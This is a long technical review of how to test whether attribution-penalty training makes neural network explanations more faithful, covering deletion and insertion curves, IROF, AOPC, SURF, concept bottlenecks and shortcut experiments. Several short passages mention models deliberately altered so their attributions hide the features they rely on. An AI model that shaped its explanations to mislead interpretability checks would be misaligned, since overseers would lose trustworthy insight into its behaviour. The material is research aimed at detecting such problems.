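Researchers can test whether training made attributions more faithful by changing the same features or concepts in a regularised and an ordinary network, then comparing each network's observed response with the one its attributions predict. The comparison is fair only if a better result comes from the attributions rather than from how the retrained network responds to damaged inputs.

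### Two conditions for faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, such as masking tokens or setting concepts to zero. Their first condition, agreement, requires the attribution to predict the effect of each intervention within a tolerance ξ:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the change in the logit, measured by running the model with and without the intervention. Δ̂ℓ is the change predicted from the attribution scores alone.

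The other condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered the intervention. Masking a token is valid if the model saw masked tokens in training, and changing a concept is valid if the new value lies within the concept's normal range. Otherwise the observed change reflects extrapolation, so predicting it correctly means little.

Post-hoc methods tend to fail one condition or the other. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the input, so it can disagree with the measured effect of removing a whole feature. Occlusion covers a feature and records the change in output, so it agrees with that intervention by definition, but a grey square used as the cover may be unlike anything in the training data.

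An absolute error tolerance can mislead when comparing two models. If a penalty halves all of a network's logits, it also halves every error, so the network may meet the tolerance even if its attributions have not improved. Dividing the error by the size of the observed change avoids this. The relative error is then 0 for an exact prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change.

### When one concept replaces another

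Suppose the bird classifier has a nonlinear output layer, with c₁ to c₄ standing for red wing, curved beak, striped tail and white throat:

ℓ = 2c₁ + c₂ + 0.6c₃ + 0.5c₄ + 1.125 × ReLU(c₂ − c₁)

For the usual photograph, the activations are 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The last term and its gradient are both zero, so activation times gradient gives contributions of 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Setting "red wing" to zero removes its contribution of 2.0, but it also makes the last term add 0.9, because this model relies more on the beak when "red wing" is absent. The logit therefore falls from 3.2 to 2.1.

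| Concepts removed | Predicted drop | Observed drop | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Curved beak | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Striped tail | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| White throat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Red wing and curved beak | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |

The relative error for "red wing" is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, only a little better than predicting no change. Yet the predicted and observed drops for the four single concepts have a rank correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.94, so correlations alone would not reveal the problem. Checking whether attribution methods agree would not reveal it either. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same four scores, because c₂ stays below c₁ along the whole straight path.

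The score of 2.0 correctly predicts the effect of removing both concepts, but not the effect of removing "red wing" alone. Shapley values would give "red wing" 1.55, the average of its effects with and without the beak, which is wrong in both cases. Testers therefore have to specify their interventions in advance, and they should remove groups of concepts as well as single ones.

### Deletion and insertion

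Most published tests check a ranking rather than the size of each score. A deletion curve records the output f, usually the probability of the predicted class, as a program removes features from the most to the least important. With n features, and x₍ₖ₎ for the input after the top k have gone, the deletion score is

(1/n) Σₖ f(x₍ₖ₎)

A deletion curve removes features in order of attribution, highest first, so a lower score is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a higher score is better. Both measure whether the most influential features come first. They use only the order of the attributions, so values of 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for four features give the same result as 4, 3, 2 and 1.

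Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the usual practice of setting deleted pixels to zero and starting insertion from a blurred image. They also describe a third option, random values with the same mean and variance as the image. Any of these can produce an image unlike those in the training data. For example, a network may respond to the sharp edges of a black patch.

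Møller and colleagues also train a second network to produce rankings that maximise the insertion score of a frozen classifier. At each training step, they pick a random k, hide all but the k top-ranked features, and adjust the ranking to keep the classifier's output close to the original. Such a method is a stronger baseline for a regularised model than plain gradients, but its insertion score is not independent evidence because the method optimises that score directly.

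Sometimes no single ranking of features is best at every step. Suppose feature A raises the output by 1 on its own, while B and C do nothing separately but raise it by 3 together. The best single feature is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can give both. Møller and colleagues argue that the best ranking also gives the best subset of every size, but this holds only if such cases do not occur.

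### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

These two measures, which DeYoung and colleagues (2020) proposed for text, test a set R of highly ranked features instead of a whole ranking:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model depends on R, and a sufficiency near zero means R alone is enough to produce nearly the same output. In the nonlinear bird model, with the logit as f, "red wing" alone has a comprehensiveness of 1.1 and a sufficiency of 1.2. Adding "curved beak" to R changes these to 2.8 and 0.4.

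Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's prediction changes when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. If the model can fall back on other evidence, the score is lower and a correct explanation can look incomplete. Sufficiency is measured by keeping only the marked words, so its results are especially likely to be distorted by inputs unlike the training text. Three words on their own are usually less like that text than a sentence with three words missing.

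### Removing regions

Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so deleting one of them may have little effect even if the network uses that part of the image. Rieger and Hansen designed *IROF* (2020), or Iterative Removal Of Features, to avoid this by removing whole regions. A segmentation program divides the image into L regions, and the average attribution of the pixels in each region determines its rank. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) defines the score as an area over a curve of class scores, each divided by the score for the intact image. As a simple average, this is

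IROF = average over images of [1 − (1/L) Σₗ f(x without the top l regions) / f(x)]

If removing four regions one after another leaves 50%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the original class score, the average is 22.5% and the result is 1 − 0.225 = 0.775, where higher is better.

A method can do well at pixel deletion and badly at IROF. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that some methods find a few pixels whose removal disturbs the network as much as possible, but don't identify the most important regions. IROF's result depends mostly on the first few regions removed and on how the segmentation program draws them. Dividing by f(x) adjusts for differences in initial confidence, but an image with a missing region is still an unfamiliar input.

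### Why these scores do not transfer between models

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in output over the deletion steps. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible AOPC values depend on the model, which undermines comparisons between models.

This directly affects tests of concentration. For example, one linear classifier might have concept contributions of 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and another 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Both logits are 3.2 and both attributions are exact, but the correct ranking gives an AOPC of 2.78 for the first, more concentrated model and 2.25 for the second. Ranking the first model's last three concepts in reverse order still gives an AOPC of 2.43, which is higher than the second model's score with a correct ranking.

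The proposed remedy rescales each score by the limits for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both correct rankings now score 1 and the partly reversed one scores 0.77. Finding the limits takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible rankings grows from 24 for four concepts to more than three million for ten. NAOPC also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since the limits come from the same masked images as the score.

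### Localisation and randomisation

The pointing game counts how often the highest point of a heat map falls inside a box or outline that a person drew around the object:

pointing accuracy = images with the peak inside / all images

Relevance mass uses the whole map. For nonnegative scores aᵢ, it is

relevance mass = Σ aᵢ inside the outline / Σ aᵢ over the image

The pointing game and relevance mass can give very different results. A map with its peak on the bird but 95% of its total relevance on the background counts as a hit in the pointing game, yet has a relevance mass of only 0.05. Relevance mass also depends on object size, so a uniform map has a relevance mass of 0.6 if the object fills 60% of the image.

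Both scores measure plausibility. They are evidence about faithfulness only if the network could not have reached its answer from anything outside the outline. Researchers can arrange this by using artificial images with random backgrounds. In photographs, a training penalty that pushes attributions into the outline will raise both scores even if the network still relies on the same parts of the image.

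Parameter randomisation needs no outline and removes nothing from the input. The test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, often one layer at a time, and recomputes the attribution:

similarity(A(f, x), A(f_random, x))

If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. An edge detector would fail the test, although its maps often look convincing. Passing is weak evidence, however, because a method that produced fresh random noise each time would also pass. The test can rule out an attribution method before a comparison begins, but it cannot show which of two trained networks has the more faithful attributions.

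### Where gradients misrank transformer components

Compensation like that of the wing and the beak also occurs in trained networks. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort short sequences of integers and tested them on longer ones. Ye ranked each network's 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 MLPs) by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, then compared this ranking with one based on how much accuracy the network lost when Ye replaced a component's output with its average.

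The two rankings had a mean correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. Across ten sorting networks that differed only in random seed, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Gradients tended to overrate attention heads in the second layer and underrate those in the last. Replacing outputs with zero instead of the average gave similar results, so the choice of baseline does not explain the mismatch.

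Removing one overrated component from a sorting network reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a network's overrated components together reduced it by 43.8. Ye presents this as 14 times the damage predicted from the individual removals. The fairer prediction is the sum of the individual losses, which is 6.2 points for two components and more for a larger group, so the combined loss is at most about seven times the prediction. That difference is still large, and removing components only one at a time would not have revealed it.

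The size of a weight gradient differs from a concept contribution because it has no sign and does not include the activation. Ye's results are therefore stronger evidence against pruning by gradient size than against activation times gradient. The networks were also tiny, although Ye argues that simple tasks should be the easiest setting for gradients.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for each component of a frozen language model, instead of deriving the ranking from one gradient. At every training step, the method draws a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged and replaces the activations of the others with their activations on a different prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Each substitute activation is realistic by itself because it comes from a real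 prompt, but the mixture may not be.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with 12 pairs of tasks and models, measures how much of a model's preference survives when only k components keep their activations:

Faith(k) = [d(k) − d(0)] / [d(all) − d(0)]

where d is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. The benchmark's main score is the area under this curve. Learned masks scored 5.6 on its secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry.

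That lead is hard to interpret as faithfulness. If the kept components reproduced the model's preference exactly at every set size, the score would be about 1, so a score of 5.6 means they exaggerate that preference more than fivefold on average. Arora and colleagues note that the score has no upper limit and that large sets of components dominate it. They add a measure called compactness, which is based on how often the kept components still favour the original answer and gives more weight to small sets. Learned masks scored higher than Integrated Gradients on compactness or slightly lower, depending on which components the researchers ranked.

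The weaker gradient methods differed from learned masks mainly on MLP blocks, and much less on attention heads. After one step of plain gradient descent, the learned mask scores are equivalent on average to a form of Integrated Gradients, and further steps can correct its errors.

A sparse autoencoder that keeps only the k most active features adds its own form of compensation, because removing one feature can let another into the selection at the next layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that this selection changed in 84% of cases for one pair of autoencoders on a small Pythia model. The usual attribution graph ignores changes in the selection, and its predictions had a median relative error of 0.739. Repeating the selection after adding the predicted changes cut the error to 0.121.

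Predicting the features better did not improve predictions of the output. When Li wrote the predicted features back into the model, the improved graph misjudged the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features that became active or inactive changed the output too much, an effect that the autoencoder's reconstruction error cancels in the real model. Tests of concept attributions should therefore measure the logit rather than stop at an intermediate layer.

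### Rebuilding the output from its concepts

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). Setting a concept to zero may leave part of it behind, alter other concepts, or create a hidden state that no real image produces. They cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on a feature it used for real ones.

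Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the input alone and asks whether the explanation is enough to calculate the outputs. For each class i, it multiplies the strength of each concept by the stated importance and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ Pₖ(h)

where Pₖ(h) is the strength of concept k in the hidden state h and αᵢₖ is its importance for the class. One error measure averages |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all logits. The other converts both sets of logits to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation implies 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this second error is 0.2.

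Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures by deliberately making explanations worse. They began with the classifier's own weights as a perfect explanation, then randomised the importances, and finally randomised the concept directions as well. The table gives the error in probabilities for a ResNet-50, averaged over ten seeds. The measure from the ICE method rebuilds the hidden state from the concepts and runs the original classifier on it. The ConceptSHAP measure trains a small network to do the rebuilding.

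| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random directions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Neither older measure uses the importances, so randomising them doesn't change either score. With ConceptSHAP's trained network, random directions scored better than the perfect explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven methods that discover concepts in trained networks, with five concepts per class. The results for object classification follow.

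| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 |

Five of the methods imply the model's top class at least 90% of the time, yet the best of them still puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. On a second task, estimating age from a face, the autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the failure to methods that find each class's concepts only in images of that class, so the concepts work poorly on other images. Several methods barely improved or got worse with more concepts, so a comparison should fix the number of concepts or report results for the full range.

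SURF has limits as a test of regularised models. Its "perfect" explanation is the classifier's own weight vector for each class, which explains nothing to a person. A concept bottleneck with a linear output layer automatically scores zero error, whatever its concepts mean. An explanation can also reproduce a model's output without predicting the effect of an intervention, since a correlated concept could stand in for the one the model uses. Kumar and Ahuja apply SURF only to the final layer and recommend pairing it with a separate study of interpretability.

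### Checking the concepts against a known answer

A post-hoc concept bottleneck keeps a trained network frozen, adds a layer that computes named concepts from its activations, and trains a new classifier on those concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study whether the concepts match their names. They call the layer faithful if it recovers the true concept labels, which is closer to what Madsen and colleagues call semantic faithfulness.

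One experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, replaced the concept layer with random projections. Accuracy rose with the number of projections, as it does when a classifier can recover the original activations from them. Bottlenecks with real concept names did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

To detect bad concepts, they used Elements, a dataset of artificial objects defined by shape, colour and texture. The true concepts and the correct rule for turning them into 36 classes are both known. They compared this fixed rule with a classifier trained on the predicted concepts. In the table, CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO are vision-language systems that supplied concept labels automatically. All figures are accuracies in percent.

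| Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated patterns, true labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Same kind of images, 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case because it learned to use whatever the concept layer gave it. The correct rule uses each concept according to its name, so applying it reveals when a name is wrong. Concept accuracy can also be misleadingly high, since one wrong attribute can change the class. With Grounding DINO's labels, accuracy was 85% on single concepts but 4% on classes, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

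Random label errors did little harm because they largely cancel out in training, but consistent errors, such as labelling every stretch of water "boat", teach the layer the wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues measure consistency by correlating label errors with the network's activations. Grounding DINO had the lowest, and so slightly the best, correlation of the three, at 0.142 compared with 0.152 and 0.155. Yet its concepts failed the correct rule most badly, so the correlation can't replace true labels.

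For concepts learned on other images, they trained a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart from their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. This estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. The same method could test Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. If a simple classifier easily separates masked images from training images, the network probably did not learn to handle the masking.

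### Building the comparison

A fair comparison uses two networks with the same architecture, data and training time, one trained with the attribution penalty and one without. Researchers should explain both networks with the attribution method used in the penalty and with methods it did not use, such as Shapley values or learned masks. If the regularised network improves only on the penalised attribution, training may have only fitted that formula. Researchers should also explain the unregularised network with the best post-hoc method available, tuned as much as the penalty was, because plain gradients are a weak baseline.

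The networks should be equally accurate, because a weaker network often assigns lower probabilities, which can't fall as far when features are removed. If the penalty reduces accuracy, researchers can stop training the ordinary network earlier to match it, or report faithfulness at several penalty strengths with the accuracy at each. They should also check confidence separately, since two equally accurate networks can have logits of very different sizes.

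It is essential to test networks trained with several random seeds. In Ye's sorting networks, gradients ranked components fairly well with one seed and worse than chance with another. Using ten thousand test images does not replace training with more seeds, because every image is run through the same trained network.

For concept models, the control is an equal number of random concepts, with the same limit on concepts per class and the same penalty. If the random concepts score as well as the named ones, the score does not depend on what the named concepts mean. At least one dataset should have a known answer, as Elements does, or a planted shortcut. Even when the rule that produced the labels is known, the network may have learned a different rule that gives the same answers. Changing one attribute of the object at a time shows which rule it learned.

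Deletion curves need an additional control, because a deletion score is an average of the network's outputs on damaged images. Retraining changes those outputs as well as the attribution. Suppose tests of two networks gave these deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Network | Its own attribution | Random ranking | Improvement over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Regularised | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

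The regularised network has the better deletion score, but it also loses confidence faster when regions are blacked out at random. Relative to random deletion, its attribution adds less than the ordinary network's does. Insertion scores can mislead in the opposite way, because training on partly hidden images, as with Jiao and colleagues' search-based loss, can raise the score for almost any ranking of regions.

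A third network can separate these effects. It trains on the same masked or cropped images as the regularised network, but without the attribution term. If its curves improve just as much, the masking was responsible. Training all the networks on masked images from the start would also make the test more valid, but the results would then apply to networks trained that way, not to the ordinary networks people use.

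The most direct measurement is still the error between the change an attribution predicts and the change observed. Researchers can set a tolerance in advance, remove concepts singly and in groups while keeping every new value within its normal range, and report the share of interventions that each attribution predicts within the tolerance. For the nonlinear bird model and a relative tolerance of 0.2, activation times gradient would correctly predict the effects of four of the five removals in the earlier table but fail on "red wing", the concept it ranks first.

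## What the training does to faithfulness

An attribution penalty can shorten a network's explanations in two ways. The network may come to rely on fewer concepts, so that changing the others has less effect on its answers. Or its answers may depend on the same concepts as before while only its gradients change, which makes the explanations shorter but no more informative.

### Changing only the gradients

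Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove that a network's gradients can change while all its predictions stay the same. The softmax function computes the probability of class y from the logits:

p_y = exp(ℓ_y) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function.

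In the linear bird classifier, the logit of the first species is 2c₁ + c₂ + 0.6c₃ + 0.5c₄, where c₁ to c₄ stand for red wing, curved beak, striped tail and white throat. Suppose there is one rival species, with the logit 0.5c₁ + 1.5c₂ + 0.1c₃ + 0.5c₄. Subtracting c₂ + 0.6c₃ + 0.5c₄ from both logits leaves 2c₁ for the first species and 0.5c₁ + 0.5c₂ − 0.5c₃ for the rival. For the usual photograph, with activations of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives:

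| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first species | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Logit of the rival | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 1, 0.6, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Effective number of concepts for that logit | 2.16 | 1 |
| Probability of the first species | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| The same probability with "curved beak" set to zero | 0.852 | 0.852 |

The explanation now contains only "red wing", but the model relies on the beak as much as before. The original explanation was also misleading. It gave "curved beak" a contribution of +0.8 to the first species, but the beak is stronger evidence for the rival species, so removing the beak makes the first species *more* likely.

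Both attributions correctly predict how the first logit changes, so both would pass a faithfulness test that measures only this logit. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy instead.

A linear output layer leaves limited room for this because it has to subtract the same weights for every photograph, so shortening the explanations for one species can lengthen those for another. A deeper network could in principle learn a g that varies with the photograph and cancels the smaller terms of whichever species it predicts.

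### What log-probabilities fix

The difference between two logits does not depend on g, because g cancels. In the example, the difference is 1.5c₁ − 0.5c₂ + 0.5c₃ both before and after the subtraction, and its effective number of concepts stays at 1.87. Log-probabilities don't depend on g either, because adding g to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The Neural LASSO differentiates log-probabilities, so a network cannot satisfy its penalty in this way. The Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency loss (CGC) lacks this protection because Grad-CAM starts from a logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard image network. After an alteration to the network that left its probabilities unchanged, Grad-CAM maps computed from logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while maps computed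 from probabilities stayed the same.

Even with log-probabilities, the slope of the loss can change a lot while the loss itself barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its slope by mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the slope can change by 10. Integrated Gradients largely avoids this because the ripple's upward and downward slopes cancel along the path.

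When a network is confident, its log-probability gradients are close to zero, so noise can also dominate them. Differences between logits do not shrink in this way. Neither quantity helps when the function is flat around the training examples, as with the snow detector.

Researchers have deliberately trained networks to give misleading attributions while keeping their predictions almost unchanged. Ordinary attribution penalties are not designed to mislead, so experiments are needed to determine whether they change what the network relies on or only its gradients.

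### Training against a planted shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues planted shortcuts in images so that they could check whether networks stopped using them. They pasted pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to identify the garment. In three versions of the data, a cue also pointed to the correct class:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner
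- the type of background photograph
- a colour tint over the whole image

In three versions of the dataset, the cue matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A fourth version had no cue. Each version had 20,000 training images and two test sets of 5,000 images. The cue matched as often in one test set as in training, but only 10% of the time in the other, which is chance level for ten classes.

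Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet. They added one of four objectives to the classification loss:

- *Sufficiency* trains the network to classify the garment on a plain background.
- *Uncertainty* trains it to give every class the same probability when a disc covers the garment.
- *Invariance* penalises the share of the attribution outside the garment's outline.
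- *Alignment* penalises one minus the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the outline.

The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives use altered images, while the invariance and alignment objectives constrain the network's plain gradients. A fifth objective combines all four. Each objective and penalty strength had five random seeds, and the ordinary networks had ten.

Constraining attributions improved the maps much more than the predictions. Importance mass (also called relevance mass) rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy with a random cue rose by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 points for sufficiency. These accuracy gains are somewhat optimistic, because the same accuracy determined the penalty strengths.

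They also tested networks on images that contained only the garment or only the cue. When the cue was a coloured square, the ordinary ResNet was more accurate on the square alone than on the garment alone, even when the square had matched only half of the training images. Sufficiency most consistently shifted reliance towards the garment, especially for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds.

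Sufficiency helped less with the tint because a tinted garment keeps its tint on a plain background. The attribution constraints were more competitive with the tint, but their gains were still small. No objective helped noticeably on the data without a cue, and the combined objective did not reliably keep the benefits of the individual objectives.

The maps also improved unevenly across attribution methods. Training on plain gradients increased importance mass for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The gains were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. If the networks had simply stopped using the background, those three methods should have shown it too. Some of the 14-point improvement therefore probably reflects a change in the gradients alone.

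### Faithfulness in the shortcut study

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing pixels in order of attribution and checking whether the network still gave its original answer. Their score is

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the answer is unchanged after i steps of removing the highest-ranked pixels first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but with the lowest-ranked pixels removed first. n is the number of steps. The cubed factor gives more weight to early steps, and a higher total is better.

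No objective consistently improved this score. For the ResNet, invariance and alignment raised it in some settings, mainly for gradient methods, while sufficiency often lowered it. The vision transformer's scores improved more often, but no objective was reliably best.

When the background matched the garment 95% of the time, training for sufficiency made the ResNet more accurate with random backgrounds and more reliant on the garment, but the score fell for all six attribution methods. When a coloured square matched the garment 95% of the time, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and importance mass, but the score also fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the map towards the garment more than it changed the network's behaviour.

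The score may also have fallen because the networks relied on different amounts of the image. Suppose that there are 20 steps, that each map correctly ranks first the pixels its network relies on, and that removing the lowest-ranked pixels never changes the answer before the last step. A network that relies on the small square may change its answer at once, for a score of about 5.5. A network that relies on a whole garment might keep its answer for three steps, which would give a score of about 2.9. A lower score after training therefore doesn't prove that the attribution became less faithful.

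### A consistency loss for brain scans

In the brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues, explanation training moved heat maps towards the tumours but did not consistently improve faithfulness. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without CGC to distinguish three types of tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the training did not use the outlines. In each of five train-test splits, all of a patient's slices were in the same set.

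| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.63 | 94.87 |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.24 | 36.02 |
| Relevance mass (%) | 11.17 | 18.01 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal, IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Pointing game and relevance mass scores improved for all three tumour types. Insertion and deletion scores each changed by 0.05, less than the standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07 across the splits, so they don't show a clear gain or loss.

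The two measures also conflicted for individual tumour types. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92, while region removal fell from 0.42 to 0.39. For meningiomas, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90, while region removal rose from 0.44 to 0.53.

The tumour outline may not be the right target for a faithful map. Earlier researchers showed that a classifier can predict tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, but the heat map peaked inside the tumour in only 7% of cases without CGC and 13% with it. The networks may have used other evidence for these tumours, or Grad-CAM may have located the evidence badly.

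Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed, so the variation across splits does not measure variation between training runs. Training crops could retain as little as 8% of a scan and could sometimes exclude the tumour. They did not measure whether the maps became more consistent under transformations, which is what CGC directly trains. The study shows that localisation can improve without better faithfulness scores, but not how often this happens.

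### Saliency-guided training

Some explanation training has improved faithfulness scores. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, hide the features with the smallest gradients and train the network to give the same answer without them. The loss is

L(f(x), y) + λ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where x̃ is the input after masking and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. For images, random values replace the masked pixels. For text, a preceding word with a larger gradient replaces each masked word. A λ of 1 worked well in all their experiments.

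This loss constrains both the network's gradient and how its output responds when the input actually changes. If the network relies on features with small gradients, replacing those features changes its output and increases the loss. Training can lower the loss by making the network rely less on them, but not by shifting all the logits by the same amount.

Saliency-guided training needs twice the memory of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and the full training run took about 3.3 times as long.

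On MNIST, Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with black. The guided network's accuracy fell faster with every gradient method they tried. They limited this test to MNIST because black is a natural background for its digits, so the altered images remain close to the training data.

The table gives their results for text with plain gradients. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are averages over several numbers of words.

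| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Guided | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| Checking claims | Comprehensiveness | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Checking claims | Sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Comparing sentences | Comprehensiveness | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
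| Comparing sentences | Sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

The film reviews give the clearest evidence that the training improves faithfulness, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also improved on that task. On the other two tasks, randomly chosen words had better sufficiency than the words selected by gradients, even after guided training.

Part of the improvement may also come from training on masked inputs. Guided networks learn to give the same answer when low-ranked words are removed, and the sufficiency test removes those words. The table has only one random baseline for both networks, so it cannot show how much better the guided network would do regardless of which words were removed.

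Ismail and colleagues also tested guided training on ten synthetic time-series datasets with known informative features. It helped convolutional networks find those features, but for transformers, precision fell for five of the six attribution methods. For example, the precision advantage of Integrated Gradients over random scores rose from 0.233 to 0.291 for the convolutional network but fell from 0.061 to 0.044 for the transformer.

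Researchers have since proposed variants, including SMOOT and HLGM, both from 2024 and cited in *SaliencyDecor* (2026). However, no one appears to have independently retested the original results.

### Training on the faithfulness score

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) describes ID-ExpO, a method that uses insertion and deletion scores as training objectives. On CIFAR-10, it had the best scores on both metrics of the methods compared, as one would expect.

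The training also improved sensitivity-n, which it did not optimise. This measure compares the total attribution of n features with the change in output when those features are removed. The improvement is evidence against narrow overfitting to the training scores, but sensitivity-n also relies on inputs with missing features, so training on such inputs could have improved this measure too.

Srinivas and Fleuret tried to separate better attributions from greater robustness to damaged images. They trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The first had a penalty on the size of the logit's gradient. The second used score matching, which treats exp(ℓ_y) as a measure of how likely an image of class y is and fits that measure to the data. The third used a loss that worsened that fit, and the fourth had no extra loss.

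Srinivas and Fleuret first removed the pixels that each network's own gradients ranked lowest and measured its accuracy. The gradient-penalised and score-matched networks did best, but they may have done so because they were more robust. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used all four sets of maps to remove pixels from images given to the same ordinary network. The maps from the gradient-penalised and score-matched networks again did better, even than the ordinary network's own maps.

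Robustness cannot explain that result. But the maps were used to describe a network other than the one that produced them, so they seem to have identified pixels that matter for classification in general. The result does not show that a penalised network's map accurately describes that network.

The networks' gradients also differed in how much they reflected the appearance of each class. Srinivas and Fleuret started from random images and repeatedly changed them to raise the logit of a chosen class. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59.5% of the images made with the ordinary network, 80.1% with the gradient-penalised one, 72.8% with the score-matched one, and only 16.4% with the one whose training had worsened the fit. A gradient that resembles a bird may therefore reflect what the network has learned about birds' appearance rather than the evidence it uses to tell species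 apart.

Score matching lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%, while the gradient penalty lowered it only to 76.6%.

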